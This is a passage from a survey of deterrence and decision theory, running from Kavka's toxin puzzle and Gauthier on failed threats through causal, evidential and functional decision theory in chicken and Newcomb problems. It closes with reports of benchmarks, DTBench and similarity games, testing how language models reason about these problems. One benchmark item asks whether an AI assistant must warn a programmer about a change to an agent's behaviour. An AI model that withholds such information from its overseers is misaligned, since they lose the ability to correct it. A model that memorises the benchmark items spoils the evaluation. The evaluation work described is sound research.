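If Ann can't simply decide to retaliate, she might be able to turn herself into someone who would, for example by cultivating a violent temper. Kavka compared this to handing control of the retaliation to a machine or to a person known to be vengeful, except that Ann hands it to her own future self. Her chances may be poor, but she can bluff while she tries, and if the danger is great enough, even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

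### The toxin puzzle

The horror of the act and the conditional form of the threat complicate the nuclear example. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) removes both. A billionaire offers Ann a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will show whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her bank account by ten in the morning, and she will then be free to change her mind.

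Ann would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by the afternoon, drinking the toxin can't affect whether she has the money. She knows at midnight that when the afternoon comes she will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. If she plans to collect the money and change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink it. The contract forbids her to use hypnosis or to give herself an extra incentive, such as hiring a killer to shoot her if she doesn't drink.

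Kavka concluded that she cannot form the intention, or at least that doing so would be extremely difficult. If intentions were commands that people give themselves, she would only have to watch the clock and give the command at midnight. He argued that our reasons limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, notes that most writers on the puzzle have asked which intentions are rational, and that the puzzle also raises hard questions about what intending is.

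Even if Ann drinks the toxin, she is much better off than if she had never formed the intention to drink it. A failed threat is importantly different, because carrying it out leaves her worse off than if she had never made it.

### Gauthier's two answers

The philosopher David Gauthier accepted that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, but he used this principle to defend carrying out a failed threat. In "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), he argued that forming the intention is rational because it has the best expected result, so acting on it must be rational too.

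In the argument that *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) reconstructs, a rational person chooses the disposition that will serve her best and then acts on it. Acting on it is rational because adopting it was, provided that nothing has happened that she did not allow for at the time. Ann allowed for a 5% chance that Ben would ignore her, so by this argument she should drive on when he does.

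Another philosopher, Mark Vorobej, objected that the best disposition changes once the threat has failed. Before then, Ann loses 0.5 on average if she is disposed to retaliate, and 1 if she is not. Afterwards, she loses 10 if she keeps the disposition and 1 if she drops it. So even if she should always act on the disposition that serves her best, she should now swerve. Gauthier had anticipated this objection, and replied that she would be counting the loss from failure twice, since she had already considered it when she adopted the disposition. MacIntosh finds this unconvincing because the first calculation also included the chance that the threat would work, and that chance is gone.

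The game theorists Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a precommitment guaranteed that the threatener would carry out the threat. Such a precommitment would solve Ann's problem by giving her the kind of device she lacks.

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gave up his defense of deterrence. The paper begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would gain by harvesting the two fields together, but the farmer with the earlier crop is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by returning his neighbor's help. If he thinks it would be rational to leave without helping, he can't sincerely assure the neighbor that he will stay to help, and each has to harvest alone.

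Gauthier proposed that the farmer should compare how he will fare if he keeps his word with how he would have fared if he had never given it. If keeping it leaves him at least as well off, he should keep it, even though breaking it would be better still. By the same test, Ann should drink the toxin. Gauthier imagined someone who convinces the billionaire by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube running from the vial into her mouth and a timer that releases the toxin in the morning. He argued that if it makes sense to endure such a night for a million dollars, it makes more sense to decide to drink the toxin without being strapped down.

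A failed threat does not pass this test, because Ann gets −10 if she drives on and would have got −1 if she had never threatened Ben. The farmer knows that his assurance has worked when the neighbor comes to help, whereas Ann learns that her threat has not helped her when Ben drives at her, however sensible it seemed when she made it. Gauthier thought that carrying it out would mean ignoring what she had just learned.

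The test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose there is an 80% chance that exchanging help will be worth 8 to the first farmer and a 20% chance that it will be worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. He expects 6.4 from an exchange, so he would like to promise his help. But if the exchange turns out to be worth nothing, he will wish he hadn't promised, and by Gauthier's test he should then break his word. The neighbor gets 10 if the farmer returns the help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she refuses to deal with him. Since he will keep his promise only 80% of the time, she expects 8 from accepting it, so she refuses.

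To allow for risks like this, Gauthier applied the test to general policies as well as to single commitments. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Suppose Ann has a policy of threatening everyone who might drive at her, and it has already deterred nine drivers when Ben ignores her. If she drives on, she will have lost 10 in all, the same as if she had swerved ten times, so she barely passes the test. With fewer successes she would fail it, unless she could expect enough later to make up the difference.

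Gauthier excluded what he called apocalyptic threats, which would harm the threatener more if carried out than the whole policy could ever benefit them. A rational agent could not sincerely make one. This would rule out threatening nuclear retaliation that would ensure the threatener's own destruction.

The revised theory avoids Gauthier's most implausible conclusion, but its test compares Ann's position with a past she can no longer choose. Even if she has deterred a hundred drivers, swerving now would save her 9 and take away nothing she has gained. Gauthier also conceded that a sincere apocalyptic threat might save someone whose rationality prevents her from making it. Her rationality would then keep her from doing as well as she could, which was his main complaint about the usual theory. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013), MacIntosh judged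 both of Gauthier's theories by how well they serve the people who follow them, and found problems with each.

### Judging the intention and the act separately

Lewis thought that Ann should form the intention, and that she should swerve if the threat fails. Gauthier had called this inconsistent, because it means approving of a policy while rejecting an act that the policy requires. Lewis replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. He admitted that doing the right thing today might cause someone to do the wrong thing tomorrow.

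In a footnote, Lewis gave an argument against his own view. To form an intention, Ann has to acquire a desire that will motivate her to act on it. If she gives herself a strong desire to crash into anyone who ignores her, crashing satisfies one of her desires and is to that extent rational. Lewis answered that it is rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire conflicts with almost everything else she wants.

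MacIntosh prefers to say that Ann's desires should change. If wanting revenge would serve Ann better, it is rational for her to come to want it, and once she does, retaliating is her best choice. But Ann would then no longer be playing chicken, so this doesn't explain why someone should choose −10 over −1. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon, 1996) sets out a contrary argument, that a genuinely rational person cannot have pointless and destructive revenge as an end.

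Lewis's view is hardest to apply when Ann agrees with it, because she then knows, while trying to form the intention, that she ought to swerve if the threat fails. She was in the same position at midnight with the toxin.

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, described a way round this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an idea he took from Schelling. An armed robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while. Threats now have no effect on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It was rational for the man to take the drug, although what he does under its influence is irrational. Parfit called this rational irrationality.

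He used another story to argue that coming from a useful disposition does not make an act rational. Two men live on a desert island. One is a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, even if it kills him. He has a bomb, and he forces the other man to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The other man frees himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", who refuses to give in to threats whatever the consequences and believes that refusing is always rational. The threat-fulfiller can see this change, so he no longer has any reason to make threats. But one day he forgets, and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, knowing that the bomb will go off, and both men die.

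Parfit thought the man had good reason to become a threat-ignorer, since the change was very likely to free him at little risk. But Parfit still thought it was irrational to die over a coconut. The man's belief that he should always refuse was not true just because it was useful to him. If the owner of the bomb also had good reason to become a threat-fulfiller, Gauthier's 1984 principle would make both the refusal and the explosion rational, which is hard to accept.

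Gauthier answered an objector who, he said, might be Parfit. He agreed that the objector's position was consistent, but asked why anyone should accept a theory of rationality that people do better by abandoning. The objector can reply that a belief can also be useful and still be false. Gauthier rejected the comparison because a belief is true or false however we reason about it, whereas he saw no similar standard for whether an act is rational, apart from good deliberation. In his view, the best way to deliberate is the one that best serves a person's aims, counting both the assurances it lets her give and the acts it leads to. Parfit and Lewis do have a separate standard for acts. They judge each act by what it will achieve from that moment on, so Gauthier's reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who already accepts that standard.

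### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen wanted to explain how a person could keep to a plan without drugs or physical restraints. His *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) compares several ways of handling a plan that one will later be tempted to abandon. A myopic chooser doesn't anticipate the temptation and gives in when it comes. A sophisticated chooser foresees it and considers only plans that she will still want to follow, which may include accepting a loss to bind herself. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best as a whole and then follows it because she has adopted it.

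The resolute Ann drinks the toxin and keeps the million dollars. The sophisticated Ann turns down the offer or, if the billionaire allows it, spends a miserable night on the couch. McClennen argued that being resolute is rational because resolute people do better. This is persuasive for the toxin, because Ann is better off even on the day she is ill, but much less persuasive for a failed threat. If threats fail 5% of the time, resolute drivers lose less on average than drivers who make no threats, but a resolute driver whose threat has failed is about to lose 10 by carrying it out instead of 1 by swerving.

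It is also unclear what happens to Ann's wish to swerve. If her resolution replaces it with a wish to drive on, then driving on is already rational under the ordinary theory, and resolute choice adds nothing. If she still wants above all to avoid a crash, she drives on against that wish only because she once decided to. McClennen thought that having adopted a plan could in itself be a reason to carry it out, but his critics deny this.

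### The moral question

An act can serve someone's aims and still be wrong, so even a complete defense of Gauthier would not show that a government may carry out a massacre. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy sets out the moral paradox as three claims:

- It is right to form the intention to kill a million North Korean citizens.
- It is wrong to kill a million people, whoever they are.
- If an act is wrong, it is wrong to intend it.

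At least one of these must be false. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny rejected the first and condemned nuclear deterrence. Kavka rejected the third. He pointed out that intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the act never takes place. His argument covers only cases where the intention will probably prevent a catastrophe and the risk of having to act on it is small.

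Kavka also concluded that a good person might have a duty to corrupt himself, for example by going through a reeducation program that would make him vengeful. Someone who was already partly corrupt might even have a duty not to reform. Kavka observed that we tend to admire most the person who sincerely tries to corrupt himself and fails.

Lewis saw no need for a single verdict on a person like this. He thought that officers who stand ready to retaliate may be protecting their country in the best way available, and may also be prepared to massacre people who had no say in the attack.

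Lewis also doubted that real nuclear deterrence involves either paradox. After an attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left, or whether destroying the enemy's remaining missiles might save it, so he would never knowingly face a choice between useless revenge and doing nothing. He could limit his intention to retaliation that might do some good, and Lewis thought this was frightening enough to deter anyone, given the size of the American arsenal. The argument is weaker for a country with a few missiles that can only reach cities, since it might have no useful way to retaliate. The argument doesn't help Ann, because she can see what will happen if she drives on.

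### Acts, intentions or dispositions

The two sides agree about Ann's payoffs but disagree about what makes an act rational. Lewis and Parfit judge each act by what it will achieve from then on, so they think Ann should swerve, whatever she intended before. Gauthier and McClennen judge an act partly by the disposition or plan it belongs to. A driver who always carries out her threats may do better over her lifetime than one who never makes any, even though she will occasionally have to crash. Kavka found a paradox because an intention can be judged either by what forming it achieves or by the act it leads to.

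Judging a disposition requires choosing when to judge it. Ann's disposition was good to have before Ben set off but bad afterwards. Gauthier judged it at the earlier time in his first theory, Vorobej judged it at the later time, and Gauthier considered her life as a whole in his second theory. Defenders of updateless and functional decision theory also evaluate more than the single act, even when the agent already knows she will lose by her choice.

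For a single failed threat, the case for swerving is stronger. Crashing gains Ann nothing, and Gauthier, who had given the best-known defense of carrying out such threats, later rejected that defense. But if Ben knows that Ann accepts this conclusion, he has no reason to believe her threat. He only needs to know whether she will swerve, not whether swerving is rational.

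## Agents that commit through their decision rule

Ann threw out her steering wheel to show Ben that she would not swerve. She might not need to throw it out if Ben could already predict what she would do. Suppose Ann is a computer program and Ben has read her code. Or suppose she is a language model, and Ben has tested a copy of her a thousand times against drivers who had no steering wheel. If the copy never swerved, Ben has much the same reason to swerve as if Ann had thrown out her wheel.

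But a readable agent can't hide her weaknesses either. If the copy swerved every time, Ben knows he can win by throwing out his own wheel. How well Ann does therefore depends on her decision rule, and philosophers disagree about which rule is rational.

### Four decision theories

The disagreement grew out of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

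Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. A causal agent takes both boxes, because nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box, and taking both gives her an extra $1,000 whatever it contains. The predictor expects this, so she usually leaves with only $1,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave an early statement of the theory in 1978. David Lewis, who thought that Ann should swerve after a failed threat, also defended it.

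Evidential decision theory, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. An agent who takes only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while one who takes both can expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes only the opaque box, even though she knows that her choice doesn't cause the money to be there.

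Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 in posts on the forum LessWrong. According to this theory, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before she observed anything. A policy specifies what an agent will do in each situation she might meet, so an updateless agent can still respond to what she sees. But she doesn't use what she has seen to reconsider which policy is best.

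Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the view that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes little sense to imagine one working properly and giving a different answer from the other. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented the theory in a leading philosophy journal.

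All four theories tell an agent to maximize an expected payoff, but they calculate it differently. If V is the payoff, a an act and x what the agent has observed, the quantities are roughly

- causal: E[V | do(act = a), x]
- evidential: E[V | act = a, x]
- updateless: E[V | policy], with no x
- functional: E[V | do(output of my procedure on x = a)]

The "do" operator changes one thing, along with whatever depends on it, and leaves everything else as it is. A causal agent treats only the effects of her act as depending on it, while a functional agent also includes accurate predictions of the act.

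*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem Newcomblike when an agent's action gives evidence about things the action doesn't cause. Chicken becomes Newcomblike if the other driver is a copy of the agent or can predict her.

### A copy, a committed driver and a predictor

Suppose Ben is an exact copy of Ann, so both go straight with the same probability p and each has an expected payoff of −10p². If Ann follows evidential or functional decision theory, she takes this into account and sets p to zero, so both swerve and get 0. Under evidential decision theory, she does this because her swerving is evidence that Ben will swerve too. Under functional decision theory, she does it because she regards both choices as the result of the same calculation.

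If Ann uses causal decision theory, she treats the probability that Ben goes straight as fixed. She goes straight if she thinks it is below 1/10 and swerves if she thinks it is above. But if Ben is a copy of Ann, he would make the same choice, so her estimate would be wrong. Her estimate is right only if it is 1/10 and she also goes straight with probability 1/10. This is the mixed equilibrium, and it gives each driver an expected payoff of −0.1.

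Exact copies are rare, so *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the reasoning to players who are only partly alike. In its model, if Ann changes her strategy, Ben makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps his old one. In a "similarity equilibrium", neither player can expect to gain by changing strategy, given the chance that the other will make the same change. If b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and if b is 1, the players must choose the strategy that is best when both use it.

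With Ann and Ben's payoffs, each driver then goes straight with probability (1 − b)/(10(1 + b)). If b is one half, this probability is 1 in 30, and the chance of a crash is 1 in 900, compared with 1 in 100 when b is 0. Moderate similarity therefore removes most of the danger, but each driver still sometimes goes straight unless b is 1.

Suppose that Ben is not a copy, and Ann sees that he has already thrown out his steering wheel. A causal Ann compares −1 with −10 and swerves. An evidential Ann does the same, since she knows that his wheel is gone. An updateless or functional Ann also swerves if Ben would have thrown out his wheel regardless of how she would respond. But anyone who knows that Ann is causal or evidential can predict that she will swerve, which gives them a reason to throw out their own wheel.

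Finally, suppose that Ben can predict Ann, and throws out his wheel only if he expects her to swerve in response. Otherwise he drops the contest and both get 0. Ann gets −1 if her policy is to swerve when his wheel is gone, so an updateless or functional Ann has a policy of refusing to swerve. A causal or evidential Ann might wish she had this policy, but she would abandon it once Ben's wheel was gone. Ben predicts this, so he throws out his wheel.

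| Ann's theory | Ben is her copy | Ben is committed regardless | Ben commits only if he expects surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Goes straight 1 time in 10: −0.1 | Swerves: −1 | Swerves: −1 |
| Evidential | Swerves: 0 | Swerves: −1 | Swerves: −1 |
| Updateless or functional | Swerves: 0 | Swerves: −1 | Would refuse, so Ben doesn't commit: 0 |

Subgame perfection excludes Ann's policy of refusing to swerve, because she would be better off abandoning it once Ben's steering wheel was gone. But an updateless agent doesn't abandon the policy, and if Ben can read Ann's decision rule, he knows she won't.

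The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. If Ben is right about Ann with probability a, refusing to yield gives her an expected payoff of −10(1 − a), because she crashes whenever he wrongly expects her to yield. Yielding gives her −a. Refusing is better if a is above 10/11, or about 91%. If he is right 99% of the time, she expects −0.1 from refusing and −0.99 from yielding.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this kind of policy with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The first box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only if she expects the agent to take that box alone after seeing it full. Agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory would take both boxes if they saw the million, so they almost always find the second box empty. An agent who follows functional decision theory would leave the $1,000 behind and therefore almost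 always finds the second box full.

They argue that both losing agents would gladly bind themselves beforehand to leave the $1,000. If binding oneself to an act is rational, they say, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one were bound. Binding oneself takes foresight and often resources, while a functional agent gets the same benefit without preparation.

They add that a rational agent should never expect information to make her worse off. An evidential agent would pay for a blindfold so that she couldn't see the boxes. Similarly, a causal Ann would do better if Ben knew she couldn't see whether he still had his wheel. A functional Ann doesn't need a blindfold, because seeing that Ben's wheel is gone doesn't make her swerve.

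### The price of refusing

Refusing to yield leads to crashes if some opponents would commit themselves regardless. Suppose that Ann's policy deters a share s of drivers, so she gets 0 against them, and that the rest throw out their steering wheels anyway and crash into her, which gives her −10. Her expected payoff from refusing is −10(1 − s). If she always yields, she gets −1, so refusing is better only if s is above 9/10.

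| Share of drivers put off | Always refuse | Always yield | Refuse only those who can be put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 90% | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 95% | −0.5 | −1 | −0.05 |
| 99% | −0.1 | −1 | −0.01 |

In this example, if Ann always refuses to swerve, the only drivers she meets who have thrown out their steering wheels are those her policy could not deter. She might then conclude that she should swerve whenever she meets one. But drivers her policy would have deterred can predict this reasoning, and they will throw out their wheels too.

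She can do much better if she has an independent way to tell the drivers apart. If Ben's wheel came off because the column had rusted through, she can swerve without encouraging anyone to threaten her. The 9/10 threshold applies separately to each group of drivers she can distinguish. A calculating driver therefore has a reason to make his wheel look rusty. He might also be updateless, with a policy of throwing out his wheel whatever she does, so her refusal to swerve doesn't deter him.

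### Threats and fixed facts

Ann should clearly steer around a boulder, because it is in the road for reasons unconnected with how she would respond. But a driver who commits because he expects her to give way might have stayed at home if she were known to refuse. Agents that use updateless or functional decision theory need to distinguish these cases, and Yudkowsky and Soares do so with a problem called the smoking lesion.

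In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent who wants to smoke doesn't know whether she has the lesion. Under the standard reading of evidential theory, she should refrain, because smoking would be bad news about her health. Causal and functional agents smoke. A functional agent doesn't imagine that the lesion would be absent if she decided differently, because the lesion is not a prediction of anyone's decision.

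Yudkowsky suggested telling the two kinds of problem apart by asking whether a causal agent would want to bind herself in advance. Before the prediction is made, she would bind herself to take only the opaque box, because this would cause the predictor to fill it. She would not bind herself to give up smoking, because that would do nothing for her health. Ann can likewise ask whether binding herself earlier would have stopped Ben from throwing away his steering wheel.

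An evidential agent can also lose money to someone who sends her good news. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, a homeowner hears a rumor of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. A reliable predictor writes to her only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay.

Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is free of termites, so an evidential agent pays. A causal or functional agent refuses, because paying has no effect on termites. If 1% of houses have termites, each agent loses $10,000 to them on average, but the evidential agent loses another $990 to the predictor. Taking every correlation into account therefore doesn't protect an agent from extortion, even though it helps against a copy.

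William MacAskill (2019) objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no sharp line between a prediction and a mere regularity. A predictor might know only that Scots usually take one box and the English usually take both. Since she has nothing like a model of the agent's reasoning, on the natural reading a functional agent should ignore the correlation and take both boxes. A lesion could also be made gradually more complicated until it worked like a predictor. At some point a tiny physical change would reverse what a functional agent should do, which MacAskill finds implausible.

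In chicken, Ben might throw out his steering wheel because drivers from Ann's town usually give way, even if he knows nothing else about her. If Ann refuses to give way, they still crash. But if all the drivers from her town refused, that would change what later opponents expect. How much weight Ann should give to this effect depends on how closely her decision is tied to the other drivers' decisions.

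Abram Demski, a researcher who works on these theories, makes a similar point in comments on MacAskill's essay. If the Scots share a reason for taking one box, such as a story they all heard as children, then imagining one Scot deciding differently may mean imagining some of the others doing so too. The link could still be too weak to make taking one box worthwhile. He also denies that sudden changes are special to functional theory, since in any theory a small change in expected payoffs can change which act is best.

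MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If its minus sign means what ours does, the two machines do different calculations, but if it marks positive numbers, they do the same calculation and write the answer differently. MacAskill thinks that whether a predictor runs the agent's procedure likewise depends on how we choose to interpret the predictor.

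A functional agent also has to imagine that a fixed mathematical procedure gives an output that it does not give. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the agent could equally conclude that the box would be full, that it would be empty or that it would contain a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what depends on a decision procedure and describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Demski agrees that this is a serious difficulty but suspects that causal theory faces a version of it too.

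For ordinary threats, Ann may not need to solve this problem. She can estimate s from how often drivers commit themselves against people known to refuse and how often they do so against people known to yield. This requires no impossible suppositions, but it helps only if opponents can tell in advance which kind of person she is.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known counterexample has two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only after predicting that she would take the right one. The predictor left a note stating this prediction. The agent can see the bomb. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice cannot affect her reputation or any later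 prediction.

A causal or evidential agent pays the $100, while a functional agent takes the left box and burns. She reasons that if her procedure output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not placed the bomb, so she could have saved $100. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows for certain what each act will bring should choose the one that is best for her.

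Demski replies that a problem like this has to include how the agent got into it. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, while a policy of taking the right box costs $100 for certain. Anyone who values her life at less than 10²⁶ dollars would choose the left-box policy. Demski compares an agent who then complains about the bomb to a gambler who has lost an excellent bet. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also defends functional decision theory by stressing that the prediction depends on the agent's own decision procedure.

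Unlike a gambler, who can't take back her stake after the dice have landed, the agent can still take the right box after seeing the bomb. The comparison with gambling leaves out this difference, which makes the case hard. Demski would answer that an agent who would change her mind on seeing the bomb never had the policy that made a bomb so unlikely. He and MacAskill agree about the probabilities but disagree about whether to judge the choice from before the prediction or from the moment the agent sees the bomb, much as Gauthier and his critics disagreed about failed threats.

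MacAskill gives another example in which using the earlier viewpoint seems absurd. Someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches, tastes both kinds and finds that she prefers hummus. He argues that if she had to maximize her expected payoff as it looked before the tasting, she would eat avocado. Demski replies that even before the tasting, the best policy was to try both and eat whichever she liked better. Updateless theory lets people learn, and it differs from ordinary theories only when someone's response to what they learn affects what they are likely to face, as it does with a predictor.

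Another commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left box, then a real agent who sees a bomb knows the predictor made a mistake, and even an updateless agent can take the right box. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the real one can't be sure she isn't the simulation. Choosing left then wouldn't harm the simulation and would save the real agent $100. But an agent who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is, would still choose right in case the bomb is real.

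The commenter concedes that updateless theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person is "me". Many people plausibly care about themselves in this way, so the commenter regards the Bomb as a real problem for humans. It may be less of a problem for an AI system, since its designers need not make it selfish in this way.

### Whether refusers do better

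Schwarz gives a less exotic counterexample to functional decision theory. A blackmailer who is very good at predicting people threatens to ruin someone unless the victim makes a single payment of $1. The victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again. An agent that follows the theory refuses to pay, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls refusing insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

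Defenders reply that functional agents end up with more of what they want. Schwarz answers that among people who have received a blackmail demand, those who pay the $1 do far better, and that functional agents have the advantage only if one also counts the demands they never receive. Counting those demands seems a fair way to judge a policy, but it makes the result depend on the environment. If someone punished functional agents and rewarded causal ones, it would be better to be causal.

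Yudkowsky and Soares exclude cases that reward or punish people for how they decide, because they consider them unfair. In their own problems, the predictor responds only to what people will do, however they reach their decision. MacAskill objects that they have not properly defined which problems are fair. Even in a fair problem, refusing to give in can be a mistake if the agent is wrong about how many opponents her policy will deter.

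In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended having no children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. A functional agent in his position therefore has children and lives a worse life than a causal agent would. Agents that treat their decision as if it settled what everyone with the same procedure does can end up worse off when they already have the benefit.

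He also argues that one can design an agent to resist blackmail without changing its decision theory. If a victim is so proud that he would rather be ruined than pay, refusing is his best act even under causal decision theory. His pride protects him as a hot temper protected the owner of the briefcase. But pride works by changing what a person wants, so it gives Ann no reason to refuse if she cares only about the payoffs in the original table.

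### Theories of choice or of commitment

MacAskill suggests that the two sides may be answering different questions. Causal and evidential theorists evaluate acts, while functional theorists often seem to ask what kind of decision-maker it is best to be. He prefers a "global" causal theory, which applies to both. On that theory, it can be right to become someone who refuses blackmail and still wrong to refuse once the blackmailer has committed. This is close to Lewis's view of deterrence and to what Parfit called rational irrationality.

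A more recent proposal treats updateless and functional decision theory as theories of commitment and leaves choice to causal or evidential theory. Everyone accepts that people can benefit from binding themselves before a threat is made. Someone who doesn't know which threats are coming could make one general commitment, to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. She then refuses blackmail to keep that commitment. She doesn't have to believe that refusing is rational on its own or that it can affect the past.

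This makes functional theory easier to accept, because binding oneself is a familiar idea and can produce the same results. But the date of the commitment may matter. Suppose Ben reads Ann's code on Monday, she makes her general commitment on Tuesday and they meet on Wednesday. A causal Ann would have no reason on Tuesday to make the commitment cover Ben, because nothing she does then can change what he read. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal agent would rewrite herself to reason differently about future predictors but keep her old reasoning for predictions already made. An updateless Ann would treat past and future predictions the same way.

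The proposal also assumes that a commitment lasts. Kavka doubted that people can form an intention they know they will have conclusive reason to abandon. Deciding to be loyal to one's earlier self doesn't make it easier to die for $100. A program could be built to keep such a commitment, as long as nobody changes its code before it has to act.

The dispute continues. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) reports that even philosophers who sympathize with the community around LessWrong often think it is wrong about decision theory. In chicken, the commitment reading explains the strongest part of the case for refusing, that a known policy can prevent a threat. It does not settle what Ann should do if the policy has failed to prevent one.

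### How language models reason about these problems

In 2024 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions that test how language models reason about Newcomblike problems. Epoch AI reports results on the current version, DTBench, which has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories. The other 130 measure its attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

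Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to favor evidential decision theory. Anthropic found the same correlation in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, as Kundu and colleagues note. This suggests that such models would recommend swerving against a copy. The correlation is little evidence of whether they would refuse a threat, because an evidential agent yields to an opponent who is already committed.

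Emery Cooper, one of the creators of the original dataset, counted 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer, after setting aside 16 questions that also measure other things. Evidential and functional theory give the same answer to 13 of the 17, so the model was departing from both. Ordinary evidential theory differed from both functional theory and an updateless version of evidential theory on only two, which is far too few to show whether the model would keep to a policy of refusing.

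The questions she set aside show how hard it is to measure attitudes. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent behave more causally than evidentially, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no every time. The dataset counts this as a causal answer, but someone who favored evidential decision theory might also answer no.

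Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in games by telling them how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%, and asking each model to choose an action ten times at each level. In the prisoner's dilemma, six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and it tended to reason causally, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never above that level. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

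In chicken, information about similarity changed the models' behavior mostly at the low end of the scale. That fits the formula for partial similarity, in which the chance of going straight falls mostly before b reaches one half.

The models were much less careful about where the score came from. When Kundu and colleagues said that it was based on random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognized that it was meaningless, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. A model that swerves whenever someone tells it that the other driver is similar would do well against a real copy but would get −1 every time against an impostor who drives straight.

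## Two sides committing at once, and the race to be first

Throwing out the steering wheel guarantees Ann a win only if Ben can't do the same. Kahn admitted that his skilful player has a problem if both drivers try it. Two equally clever drivers have no reason to expect that only one of them will.

### Both wheels out of the window

Suppose Ann and Ben decide at the same moment whether to throw out their steering wheels, and each then sees what the other has done. If only one of them has thrown out the wheel, the other swerves. If both have, they crash. If neither has, they play ordinary chicken, and we assume they play its mixed equilibrium, which is worth −0.1 to each.

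| | Ben keeps his wheel | Ben throws it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps her wheel** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, +1 |
| **Ann throws it out** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is the original payoff table with −0.1 in place of 0, so the drivers are now playing chicken over who gets to commit. In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver throws and the other doesn't. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which both randomize. If Ben throws out his wheel with probability d, Ann's expected payoffs are

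- throwing: (1 − d)(+1) + d(−10) = 1 − 11d
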